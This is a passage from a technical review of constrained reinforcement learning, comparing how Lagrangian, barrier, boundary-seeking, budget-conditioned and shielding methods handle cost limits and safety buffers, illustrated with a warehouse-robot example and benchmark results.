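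At a limit of 400 on the velocity tasks, the gradient update gave average costs of 357.75 on Hopper, 381.70 on Walker2d, 315.36 on HalfCheetah and 323.48 on Ant. These are 5% to 21% below the limit, so the agents used a smaller share of it than they did at a limit of 25. The standard deviations on HalfCheetah and Ant were 191 and 163, which suggests that some runs ended far below the limit and others close to it or above it. The runs with low cost may not have learned to go faster, so the lower averages don't show that the agents were cautious.

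The controller missed its limit most clearly on Goal with a limit of 10, where the average cost was 27.47 ± 2.13, probably because both of its gains were only 0.0001. With those gains, a cost 17 above the limit raises the multiplier by only 0.0017 per update, or about 3 over the whole run if it updates once per batch of 20,000 steps. The multiplier started at 1, and the fixed value for this limit was 4.67, so the run may have ended before the multiplier could get that high. The proportional term was also tiny. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are thousands of times larger. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this one setting than about controllers in general, and Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other settings.

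The results of Belouadah and colleagues are a useful check because they come from a different team and include other robots. On nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's final costs ranged from 22.0 to 30.5 and averaged 25.1. With the PID controller, the average was 25.4. Both averages are close to Spoor and colleagues' 24.3.

A cost near the limit doesn't mean the agent earned a high return. On the Goal task with the Point robot, the PID agents had a cost of 25.1 and a return of only 6.4, while the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents had a cost of 22.0 and a return of 21.8. The PID agents probably had not learned the task well, though at a single limit they could be mistaken for aimers. A clumsy robot can use up its allowance by running into hazards, and the controller holds its cost near 25 whether or not it reaches any goals. With other controller gains, Spoor and colleagues' PID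 agents had a return of 24.7 on the easier Goal level.

### Training with a stricter limit

A method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that break it, and most users do only a few runs. Spoor and colleagues therefore raised the question of stricter training limits. The study doesn't test stricter limits directly, but its results allow a rough estimate of the buffer needed.

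Suppose a user wants nine out of ten training runs to have an average cost of at most 25, and assume that costs across seeds follow a bell curve whose spread doesn't depend on the limit. With the gradient update, the buffer would have to be about 1.2 on Goal, 7.5 on Hopper and 17 on HalfCheetah. A standard buffer of 5 would therefore be several times larger than Goal needs and far too small for HalfCheetah. These figures are uncertain, because ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the spread does change with the limit. On Goal, the standard deviation was 0.56 at a limit of 25 and 2.46 at a limit of 10.

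The navigation results at a limit of 10 suggest that training with a stricter limit lowers the cost, as intended. The gradient update gave average costs of 9.61 on Circle, 9.06 on Goal, 7.78 on Button and 8.88 on Push, with standard deviations between 1.5 and 3.7. If the true limit had been 25, nearly every run would have kept most of the buffer of 15, though on Goal this would have meant giving up about 70% of the return. The agents would still have used almost all of the limit they trained with.

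## Training methods that hold the policy inside the limit or pull it onto it

A Lagrange multiplier falls whenever cost is below the limit, so it gradually removes any slack. Barrier methods instead charge the agent for getting close to the limit, and the charge grows without bound as cost approaches it. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, brought this idea from ordinary optimisation into safe reinforcement learning. Their agent maximises:

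R(π) + (1/t) × log(d − C(π))

The quantity inside the logarithm is the slack. The user chooses t, and a larger t makes the barrier weaker.

### How much slack a barrier leaves

Suppose return rises by k for each extra unit of cost. The same unit of cost lowers the barrier term by 1/(t × slack). The agent stops where the gain and the loss are equal:

k = 1/(t × slack), so slack = 1/(tk)

For the robot with a cautious and a fast policy, k is 0.25. With t = 1 the slack is 4, so under a limit of 25 the robot settles at a cost of 21 and a return of 14, although it could reach 15 within the limit. If the user raises the limit to 40, the cost rises to 36. The robot therefore keeps a buffer, but nobody chose its size in units of cost.

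If the designer doubles every reward, k becomes 0.5 and the slack shrinks to 2, although the floor, the hazards and the best policies stay the same. Changing the units of cost has no such effect. If each unsafe step cost 2 and the limit were 50, the slack would be 8, which is still four unsafe steps.

The value of t fixes how much reward the robot gives up, which is k × slack, or 1/t, whatever k is. Liu and colleagues prove a general version, in which a barrier for one limit loses at most 1/t in reward compared with the best policy. The buffer is therefore wide where extra cost would add little reward and thin where it would add a lot. This is a reasonable way to give up a fixed amount of reward for safety, but a poor way to cover a possible error of 5 in the limit, because the buffer shrinks as deliveries become more valuable while the error stays the same.

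Their advice on choosing t makes the scale problem worse. They usually start from the highest return the agent can get and then search for a better value. For the example robot, that starting value is t = 20, which gives a slack of 0.2. Doubling the rewards gives t = 40 and k = 0.5, which reduces the slack to 0.05.

A barrier also adds its own margin to any buffer built into the limit. With an inner limit of 20 and t = 1, the robot settles at 16, which is 9 below the true limit of 25. Only the 5 between the two limits is secure, because the other 4 depends on t and the reward scale.

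The barrier pushes cost down even when extra cost would bring no extra reward. Liu and colleagues tested this with a Point robot that collects apples and should avoid bombs. They raised the limit to an average of one bomb per episode, which was loose enough that constrained agents earned almost the same reward as unconstrained ones. The barrier agent settled at about 0.25 bombs per episode, while an agent trained with CPO rose from about 0.8 before training to about 1.

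They concluded that CPO always pushes cost to the limit, which would mean that it aims for the limit. But CPO has no term that rewards higher cost. It may have collected apples without avoiding cost because nothing penalised cost below the limit. Raising the limit again, to 2, would have helped to settle this.

### Softer barriers

The logarithm has no value at or above the limit, so the formula fails if training starts with an unsafe policy or if one update overshoots. Two later methods extend the penalty past the limit and so lose the guarantee that the agent stays within it.

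*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm only while slack is at least 1/τ², where τ plays the role of t. Closer to the limit and beyond it, the penalty is a straight line with slope τ. The slack is still 1/(τk) if k is at most τ. If k is larger, the penalty rises too slowly to stop the agent.

In 2024, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, proposed a "permeable" penalty, which is close to zero deep inside the limit and close to a straight line far outside it:

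penalty = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(β × (C(π) − d)))

A smaller β lets more of the penalty leak inside the limit. The slope is exactly one half at the limit and never exceeds 1. The next table shows where the two-policy robot would settle under a limit of 25 if t, τ and β were all 1 and the designer multiplied the rewards:

| Rewards multiplied by | k | Logarithmic barrier | Proactive penalty | Permeable penalty |
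|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 24.3 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

In the last row, both soft penalties let the robot run fast in every episode.

The proactive method did leave a small, steady buffer in its published tests. Yang and colleagues trained four walking and hopping robots, six runs each, with limits at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The average costs were:

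| Task and limit | Proactive penalty | Logarithmic barrier | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 239 | 247 | 259 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 313 | 344 | 295 |
| Ant, 465 | 449 | 505 | 467 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 432 | 476 | 515 |

The proactive agents stayed 3% to 6% below the limit, and the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals were also below it. They also earned the highest return on Hopper and Walker2d. The logarithmic barrier earned a higher return on the other two tasks but broke the limit on both. Yang and colleagues found that a larger τ raised both return and cost, as the slack formula predicts. They did not report a test with rescaled rewards, which would show how reliable the buffer is.

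The second part of their method may work against the first. Near the limit, it gives the agent a bonus for actions that strongly affect cost, and the bonus grows as slack shrinks. Yang and colleagues intend the bonus to guide exploration and keep the agent within the limit. However, the formula uses only the size of the effect, not its direction, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

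The permeable method ended closer to the limit. Its average cost was between 22 and 27 on six of eight tasks with a limit of 25. The full algorithm also gives the penalty an adjustable weight. This weight follows the ordinary multiplier update, so it eventually removes the slack that the leak creates.

On the other two tasks the cost was well below 25, but the leak probably wasn't the reason. All nine methods in the comparison had zero cost on one task, and the three Lagrangian methods were also below 6 on the other. The logarithmic barrier did much worse in these tests, with a cost above the limit on seven tasks and as high as 143 on the hardest.

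### Why other methods can stop short

A method can leave slack even if it doesn't penalize cost inside the limit. Switching methods such as CRPO take a step to increase reward when the policy is within the limit and a step to reduce cost when it isn't. Suppose each reward step raises the warehouse robot's cost by 1 and each cost step lowers it by 10. Under a limit of 25, the cost climbs to 26, drops to 16 and climbs again. It averages 21, and the slack comes from the size of the cost step. A cost step also ignores reward, so it may move the robot to a policy, such as avoiding the whole aisle, from which no small change increases deliveries.

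Projection methods move the policy back into the allowed set after each reward step, using an approximation of the cost to find that set. If the approximation is too pessimistic, the policy lands further inside than necessary. The projection doesn't later move it back out to the limit, because any policy inside the set is acceptable. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as often too conservative to be useful. This is at most a tendency, since the projection method PCPO broke the limit on six of eight tasks in tests by Dey and colleagues.

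P3O applies no penalty inside the limit and a fixed penalty σ for each unit of cost above it. In theory, any σ at least as large as the best multiplier gives exactly the right policy, with no slack. According to Sun and colleagues, in practice a σ that is too large makes the agent avoid going near the limit, so it doesn't explore the high-reward policies there. Their results for the Point robot on the Circle task fit this account. P3O had a cost of 1 and a return of 56, while their own method had a cost of 14 and a return of 96.

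Their other example of excessive caution, P3O on the Swimmer velocity task, doesn't fit. The agent's average cost there was 43, above the limit of 25, so it was unsafe as well as unproductive. They call it overly cautious because its actions varied little.

### Adjusting the limit until the agent reaches it

Some researchers treat slack as a failure of training and design methods to remove it. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the algorithm move its own working limit. Training starts with a loose one and proceeds as follows:

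1. The agent maximises reward under the current working limit.
2. It minimises cost while keeping the reward it has reached, and the resulting cost becomes the new working limit.
3. It repeats these two steps until reward and cost stop changing.
4. If the average cost is within a small tolerance of the desired value, training ends.
5. If the cost is too high, the algorithm tightens the working limit and moves to the nearest policy that meets it. If the cost is too low, it loosens the working limit and returns to step 1.

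Under this rule, the search continues if an agent settles at a cost of 10 when the desired value is 25. With an adjustment factor of 0.5, the working limit would rise to 17.5. This can help an agent move away from an overly cautious policy that small steps can't improve.

The search aims for the limit even when the policy does not. If the warehouse robot has a limit of 60 and already uses all ten of its shortcuts, step 2 removes any idling on the oil because idling earns no reward. The cost therefore stays at 50, and the algorithm keeps loosening the limit without meeting its stopping rule.

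Ma and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on four navigation tasks with a desired cost of 25. Their method ended at costs of 26.9, 24.3 and 26.7 on three of them. On the Circle task with the Point robot it ended at 1.1, far below the target, presumably because training ran out of samples first. Its return there was 27.1, compared with 32.7 for CPO at a cost of 12.9. On this task, the method left more of the allowed cost unused than CPO did and earned less reward, which it was designed to prevent.

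They judged a solution better the closer its cost was to the desired value. On the Goal task with a wheeled robot, where the limit was 25, this favours their agent's cost of 26.9 over PPO-Lagrangian's 21.0, although only PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit. Their agent earned more reward, 26.5 against 20.7, but a user who needs a cost below 25 can't use it.

In a further test, a simulated four-legged robot had eight costs, each with a limit of 2. The adversarial method earned 9% more reward than the logarithmic barrier alone, and all three of the costs that mattered ended below their limits, at 1.4, 1.7 and 0.9. The extra reward came from a better policy and did not require the agent to use up every limit.

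### A term that raises cost

The Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient of Fan and colleagues builds the pull towards the limit into every update. Let g_r and g_c again be the directions in which small changes to the policy raise reward and cost fastest, and let δ = C(π) − d, which is negative when there is slack. The update has two parts:

reward part = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) × g_c

boundary part = −δ × g_c / (‖g_c‖ + ε)

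step direction = reward part + η × boundary part

The reward part excludes any component that would change cost, so a small step along it raises reward while keeping cost constant. The boundary part moves cost towards the limit from either side. The user sets η, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The same step follows from an ordinary penalty on cost with this multiplier:

λ = ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² + η × δ / (‖g_c‖ + ε)

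The first term is the local value of a unit of cost. Suppose it is 0.25, the cost gradient has length 1, and η is 0.1. Then λ is 0.25 at the limit, zero with slack of 2.5, and −0.75 with slack of 10. When λ is negative, the update rewards the agent for incurring cost, which can't happen with an ordinary multiplier because it can't go below zero.

Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side. They assume that:

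- reward and cost change smoothly with the policy, and their gradients are bounded;
- the cost gradient never gets close to zero, and the gap δ is bounded;
- the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite;
- the algorithm knows the gradients and δ exactly.

None of these assumptions requires extra cost to bring extra reward. The theorem that the best policy lies on the boundary does need such a condition, that every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, but the algorithm doesn't check whether it holds. For example, suppose the warehouse robot has a limit of 60 and a cost of 50. More time on the oil earns nothing, so the first term of λ is zero, and with the numbers above λ is −1. The update therefore pushes the robot to idle on the oil until its cost is 60. If idling also delayed deliveries, the robot would both lose reward and become less safe.

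The paper's convergence result allows for this. If training settles, it does so at a point where no small change along the boundary improves reward. That point satisfies the usual conditions for a constrained optimum only if it is also the best nearby policy that meets the limit. Otherwise the final multiplier can be negative, which means reducing cost would raise reward.

A correction can act on just one side of the limit. Belouadah and colleagues add one that is active only above the limit, and they prove that the modified problem has the same candidate solutions as the original. Their correction speeds up the return to safety and leaves the use of slack to the ordinary multiplier. Fan and colleagues could probably keep most of their method's benefit by applying the upward pull only when ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is positive, which would make the agent a spender.

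In practice the algorithm also has to estimate δ. It combines a neural network's prediction of cost with a correction from recent episodes, a heuristic that Fan and colleagues say isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. As with a Lagrange multiplier, any error in the estimate shifts the true cost the agent settles at.

### One task and two baselines

The paper's only benchmark test, mentioned earlier, used the easier Goal level with the Point robot. The new method earned more reward there than CRPO and ESPO. ESPO adjusts each update according to how much the reward and cost gradients agree. Fan and colleagues say this result doesn't imply a general ranking of the methods.

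The experiment had no ordinary Lagrangian agent as a baseline, and Spoor and colleagues' gradient update already averaged a cost of 25.5 on this task with a limit of 25. The result therefore suggests that going up to the limit increases reward on this task, but it doesn't show that the signed term is necessary to reach it. CRPO also isn't reliably conservative here, since Ma and colleagues ran it from the same software library, OmniSafe, and reported a cost of 29.9 with the same limit. Different settings could explain why the CRPO results disagree, but the disagreement makes one experiment with two baselines weak evidence.

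### Scoring unused cost as a shortfall

Fan and colleagues' main diagnostic is "boundary proximity", the absolute difference between measured cost and the limit, where smaller is better. With a limit of 25, costs of 20 and 30 both score 5, and a cost of 40 gets a better score (15) than a cost of 5 (20). The measure is useful for checking whether a controller tracks its target, but it is flawed as a measure of safety because it ignores whether the cost is above or below the limit.

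The argument for it is that an agent that leaves part of its cost limit unused may be giving up reward, but as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, the unused amount doesn't measure reward. On the Circle task, for example, Spoor and colleagues' fixed-multiplier agents left about 20 units of the limit unused, and their controller agents left less than 2. The two groups' proximity scores differ by a factor of more than ten, but their returns differ by only 2%.

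Sun and colleagues' results show the opposite pattern on the HalfCheetah velocity task, where the two agents with costs closest to the limit of 25 had the lowest returns. Their costs were 21.0 and 27.8, and their returns were below 1,900. The other three agents had costs between 0.5 and 5.1 and returns between 2,875 and 3,053. Each algorithm had only one training seed, but the differences are large.

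The same experiment shows that the score depends on how the evaluator runs the agent. Sun and colleagues' own HalfCheetah agent had a cost of about 24 during training, when it chose its actions partly at random to explore. In the evaluation it always took its preferred action, and the cost fell to 5.1. An evaluator who looked only at the evaluation cost might conclude that this agent keeps its buffer, though it used nearly its whole limit during training.

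A boundary-seeking method removes any slack that the user hoped for but did not specify. If the user builds in a buffer by training with a limit stricter than the true one, the method preserves that buffer. The evaluator then has to measure proximity to the stricter limit, because measuring from the true limit would count the buffer as a shortfall.

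## Giving the agent the limit or its remaining budget as an input

The training methods described so far use the cost limit to adjust the policy, but the policy doesn't receive the limit as an input or track the cost already incurred. A warehouse robot that was on the oil for 20 steps before noon behaves the same in the afternoon as one that avoided it. This does not hurt performance when the limit is on average cost, because a policy that depends only on the current state can match any other. But the robot needs to track its cost if every episode must stay within the limit.

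A designer can show the agent how much of its budget remains, or train one policy to obey whichever limit the user enters. Some methods do both. Training for different limits lets the user change the limit, or add a buffer, without retraining. The effect on a buffer depends on whether the agent learns to treat the number as an allowance to use when doing so increases reward, or as a total to match.

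### Counting down the budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. It starts at the limit d, and after a step with cost c it becomes:

z_next = (z − c) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ makes the unspent budget grow a little at each step, because later costs count for less. In the experiments γ was 1, so z was the starting budget minus the costs so far. A robot that starts with 25 and spends five steps on the oil has 20 left.

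While the remaining budget z is zero or more, the agent earns its normal reward. Once z drops below zero, it gets a fixed penalty n at every step instead. With an infinite penalty, the best policy for this modified problem is also the best policy that stays within the budget in every episode. In practice n has to be finite. On a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but at values of 10,000 and above some episodes went over budget again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

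Under this design, incurring cost within the budget hurts the agent only by removing later options. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes each unit of cost equally throughout the episode. Here the penalty depends on what the robot could still do with the budget, and it falls to zero by the end. With ten minutes left in the shift and 10 units unspent, the robot should take any shortcut that gains anything. The design therefore produces an agent that spends its buffer, so a user who wants to keep a buffer of 5 has to start the count at 20 instead of 25.

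Once a robot has gone over its limit, it has no incentive to stay off the oil for the rest of the shift, because every later step brings the same penalty whether or not the robot touches oil. The same is true under a probability limit.

In a double pendulum experiment, Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, z, from the agent. Its cost fell far below the budget of 40 and it did much worse at the task, apparently because it could not tell how much budget it had left. Hiding z did little harm on a simpler pendulum that always started near the same position, because episodes were so alike that the agent hardly needed to know its remaining budget.

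When the budget was changed to 40 or 80 after training, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes went over. Policies that started each training episode with a random budget between 5 and 100 stayed within the new budgets more reliably.

### The smallest budget that keeps an action safe

An agent with a hard budget has to know which actions it can still afford. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, studied tasks in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none. They define the minimal budget k*(s, a) as the smallest budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of finishing within it:

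k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

The maximum accounts for the worst possible outcome, and the minimum accounts for the agent choosing its safest action afterwards. An algorithm finds k* by setting it to zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. The agent may then take only actions whose minimal budget is no larger than its remaining budget.

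Suppose the warehouse robot may spend at most 3 steps on the oil per shift. At the first corner it can take a short way with two steps on oil, which leaves time for one extra parcel, or a clean long way. At the second corner it can drive straight to the dock, or fetch an order of four parcels through an aisle with one step on oil. In the aisle it slips 10% of the time and spends a second step on the oil. Working backwards from the dock gives:

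| Choice | Minimal budget |
|---|---|
| Second corner, straight to the dock | 0 |
| Second corner, through the aisle | 2 |
| First corner, long way | 0 |
| First corner, short way | 2 |

The aisle needs a budget of 2 although it usually uses only 1, and it would still need 2 if the robot slipped once in a million trips. At the first corner the robot has 3 units, enough for either way. If it takes the short way, it reaches the second corner with 1 unit, cannot enter the aisle, and ends the shift with one extra parcel. If it takes the long way, it still has 3 units and can fetch all four. The minimal budgets only rule out actions that might break the limit, so the robot has to learn from the reward that taking one parcel now means losing four later.

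After taking the long way, the robot finishes with an average cost of 1.1 out of 3. It leaves the rest of the budget unused because nothing useful fits within it, though the result looks like a well-kept buffer. With a budget of 4, the short way and the aisle both fit, and its average cost rises to 3.1.

Learning minimal budgets takes little data, because the algorithm only has to learn which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, then with S states, A actions and an allowed failure probability δ, the algorithm needs about (1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ) samples of each action in each state. For 20 states, 5 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,100 samples. The method is weakest when accidents are rare. For the one-in-a-million slip, it would need about 11 million samples.

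In the paper's toy problem, one action earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. With a hard budget of 5, the best policy causes exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. With an average limit of 5, the best policy that doesn't count the damage so far exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

### Budget-conditioned safety sets

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) applies a similar rule to limits on average cost. An action a in state s is safe if Q*(s, a) ≤ δ, where δ is the budget and Q*(s, a) is the lowest average future cost the agent can achieve after taking that action.

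A plain countdown doesn't work with this rule when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot reaches the second corner with a budget of 1.5. The aisle costs 1.1 on average, so the rule allows it. One step on the oil leaves 0.5. If the robot then slips, it can't avoid another unit of cost, and no action fits the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update, which they call soft budget-tracking:

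δ_next = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ

The agent's new budget is its spare allowance plus the unavoidable cost of its new state. Ignoring discounting, the spare allowance in the aisle is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, so the budget becomes 1.4 after a slip and 0.4 otherwise. Any policy restricted to the safe actions then provably keeps its average cost within the original limit. But the budget no longer measures how much of that limit is left, because it is higher after a slip than without one. A shift with a slip costs 2, although it began with a budget of 1.5.

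The BCRL algorithm learns only from logged data. It first estimates Q* while ignoring reward. It then attaches a random budget of at least Q* to each logged step and trains an ordinary algorithm to maximise reward. On 38 benchmark tasks with three limits each, its average cost was 57% of the limit on Safety Gymnasium, 67% on a second set of simulated robots and 81% on a driving simulator.

In these figures BCRL stays well below the limit, but they don't show that it gives up reward to do so. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested CAPS, which switches between ready-made policies according to the budget (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*). On Safety Gymnasium, CAPS used 76% of the limit and earned slightly less reward than BCRL. Some of BCRL's slack probably comes from the method itself, because restricting the agent to safe actions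 excludes some policies that would meet the average limit. In a grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could calculate the optimum, BCRL matched it when moves were predictable and earned a little less when they were noisy. The benchmark averages combine all three limits, so they don't show whether cost rose with the limit.

### Requesting a return and a cost

A decision transformer is a neural network, of the type used for language models, that learns by imitation. It reads a logged run as a sequence of states and actions, each step labelled with the reward still to come. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added a second label for the cost still to come. The network learns to predict the logged action from the recent history and both labels. At run time the user supplies the starting labels, for example a reward of 80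 and a cost of 10, and the program subtracts each step's reward and cost as they occur.

In the logs, the cost label is the amount that the run actually went on to incur. A request for a cost of 25 therefore calls up the behaviour of runs that ended at 25, including runs that could have earned the same reward for less. Take three logged shifts of the warehouse robot:

| Shift | Parcels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
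| A | 35 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 60 |

In shift C the robot idled on the oil and lost time. If a user requests 30 parcels at a cost of 60, shift C is the closest match, and a network that copies it is an aimer. If the user requests 40 parcels at a cost of 60, no shift matches, and it is hard to predict whether the network will come closer to the requested reward or the requested cost.

Liu and colleagues deal with such incompatible requests by adding relabelled runs to the training data. Their procedure:

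1. picks a cost between the lowest and highest in the logs;
2. picks a return above the best that any run achieved at that cost;
3. finds the highest-return run whose cost is no greater than the chosen cost;
4. adds a copy of that run, labelled with the impossible request.

For a requested cost of 60 and 40 parcels, the procedure copies shift B, so the network trains on an example in which the request was 60 and the robot stopped at 50. Because step 3 accepts any cost up to the requested one, relabelling turns the request from a target into an upper limit. However, shift C stays in the data under its own label, so a modest reward request can still make the robot idle. Whether this agent spends or aims may depend on the reward that the user requests alongside the cost.

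Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in which robots run between boundaries or around a circle, with a cost limit of 10:

| Method | Reward (0 to 100) | Cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| The same without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary decision transformer with a cost label | 86.4 | 4.42 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 71.0 | 0.39 |

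A cost label alone does not control cost. Most of the improvement came from relabelling and from letting the network choose actions with some randomness.

### Several budgets at once

With several limits, a return that suits one budget may be impossible under another. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) built a system that itself chooses which return to request. Most of their tasks have three budgets: one for collisions or boundary crossings, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly.

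Each budget has its own "expert" network, which predicts a suitable return from the recent history and the remaining amount of that budget. Each expert trains on a subset of the logged runs, chosen by taking the half with the lowest cost of the type it covers and then keeping the fifth of those with the highest return. A router network weights the predictions based on the robot's state and the fraction of each budget that remains. The system multiplies the weighted predictions together, samples a return from the result, and passes that return to a network that imitates logged actions.

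The product acts like an average, so the weights matter. If the collision expert predicts a return of 80 and the speed expert predicts 60, with equal certainty and equal weights, the system requests about 70. That may exceed the speed budget, so the router has to learn to favour the tighter budget.

Ni and colleagues changed the budgets after training and grouped the changes by their distance from the nearest combination in the logs (the root mean square of the relative changes). The cost figure is the highest of the costs, each divided by its own budget:

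| Budgets | Distance | Tasks | Reward | Cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0 | 6 | 81.4 | 0.96 |
| Slight shift | up to 5% | 9 | 82.4 | 0.97 |
| Moderate shift | 5% to 10% | 1 | Competitive; chart only | Within budget; chart only |
| Severe shift | 10% to 15% | 1 | Competitive; chart only | Within budget; chart only |

CORMA met all its budgets in 26 of the 30 seen combinations and on all nine tasks with a slight shift. The evidence for moderate and severe shifts is much more limited, since it comes from one task with a circling drone. A "severe" shift is also a change of only 15%, although a single budget can change by 26% if the other two stay the same.

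A version of the Constrained Decision Transformer with several cost labels did much worse. On the three tasks that appear in both of the first two rows, its cost averaged 1.35 times the budget for combinations it had seen and 1.98 times after a slight shift. If the policy had followed the new number, its cost would have changed by a few per cent, so it seems to have lost control of cost when the request was unfamiliar.

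### Following the hazard or the number

Actual cost follows the requested cost, at least for the Constrained Decision Transformer. When Liu and colleagues fixed the requested reward and raised the requested cost, the actual cost also rose and stayed at or below the requested level. But they had chosen data in which the highest-reward runs exceed the cost limit, so an agent that spends its budget to earn more reward would have produced the same pattern.

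The source of the logs makes this harder to interpret. The runs came from training a Lagrangian agent with the PID controller while gradually loosening its limit. Such an agent is a spender once it has learned the task, so it incurred high costs in many runs because doing so earned more reward. A network that simply reproduces the requested cost would copy this pattern and look like a spender too. Logs from clumsy robots, which incur high costs without earning more reward, could reveal the difference.

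CORMA's results don't establish that cost changes with the requested budget. A policy that ignored the budgets and always incurred 97% of the original ones would have the same average when budgets changed by 5% in both directions. If all budgets fell by 5%, its cost would be 102% of the new ones, and if they rose by 5%, it would be 92%, which still averages 97%. With changes of 15% in both directions, the average would be 99%, still within budget. Ni and colleagues tested both tighter and looser budgets but did not report the results separately, which would have settled this.

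Liu and colleagues found some evidence that requesting more reward can raise cost even when actual reward stops rising. They fixed the requested cost and raised the requested reward. Actual reward rose and then levelled off below the requested amount, but without relabelling, cost kept climbing until it broke the limit. With relabelling, cost stayed within the limit. The experiment did not vary the requested cost, so it does not show whether requesting a higher cost would have the same effect.

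In Brahmanage and Kumar's tests on the HalfCheetah velocity task, however, the cost request did not act as a target for the Constrained Decision Transformer. The method earned the highest reward of the five tested with a cost of only 1% of the limit, while the other four had costs between 62% and 100% of it. Relabelling may have taught the network to treat the requested cost as an upper limit, or the reward request may have produced fast runs that happened to incur almost no cost.

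When Liu and colleagues requested a higher cost than any logged run had incurred, the Constrained Decision Transformer's actual cost levelled off. A simpler imitation method that also received the cost limit as an input did worse, with its cost rising sharply on one task and its reward falling on the others. The levelling off is reassuring, but it is unclear whether the network learned that more cost brings no more reward or just had no higher-cost runs to copy. A request that becomes negative after an overshoot is also outside the training range, because the labels in the logs never go below zero.

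No experiment in these papers shows whether a policy responds to the hazard or to the number it is given. A suitable test would use logs that include wasteful runs like shift C, keep the requested reward fixed, and raise the requested cost from 50 to 60. Liu and colleagues came close when they removed the high-reward unsafe runs from their data, so that the best remaining runs met the limit, but they used that data to test algorithms that receive no cost request.

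A user can still add a buffer to such a policy by requesting 20 when the true limit is 25. It helps to measure the realised cost at several requests first, because a request of 10 produced costs from 4.5 to 8.8 across Liu and colleagues' five tasks. However, anyone who can enter the request can also remove the buffer without retraining the robot.

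## Shields and safety filters, and how training adapts to their thresholds

A shield holds the buffer outside the policy, so it works even with a policy that ignores its limit. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced the idea to reinforcement learning. At each step, a shield:

1. observes the current state;
2. uses a model of the environment to predict where an action could lead;
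3. compares the prediction with a threshold;
4. allows the action or prevents it.

A shield can act before the agent chooses, by masking unsafe actions so the agent picks from the rest, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe action. Engineers often call the second kind a safety filter.

Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The inflow valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in or 3 litres can drain out. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres.

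These margins are only as large as the slow valve requires, because the shield interferes only when an action could lead to a violation. A user who wants 5 litres of spare room has to lower the upper limit to 95, and the shield then forbids opening the valve above 88. If a fuller tank saves energy, the agent can learn to fill it to whatever threshold the shield enforces.

The guarantee depends on the model. If the pump could deliver 3 litres per second instead of the assumed 2, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102.

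### Risk thresholds and how risk adds up

When accidents happen partly by chance, a shield that blocks every action with any risk may block almost everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a softer rule. For each action a, their shield calculates v(a), the probability of an accident if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. With v_min for the safest available action, it allows a if:

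δ × v(a) ≤ v_min

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows every action. At δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. That means a risk of up to 2% in an open aisle where the safest move has a 1% risk, and up to 40% in a crowded corner where the safest move has a 20% risk. A relative rule like this always leaves the robot at least one allowed action, which a fixed threshold might not, but few users would knowingly accept a 40% risk. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky action.

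On a slippery floor, a risk threshold works as a minimum distance from the hazard. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a slippery grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. Suppose the agent slips one square towards the lava on 10% of its steps. Next to the lava, its immediate risk is 10%. One square further away, it would have to slip twice in a row to reach the lava, a 1% chance. A threshold of 5% would therefore keep it off the squares beside the lava.

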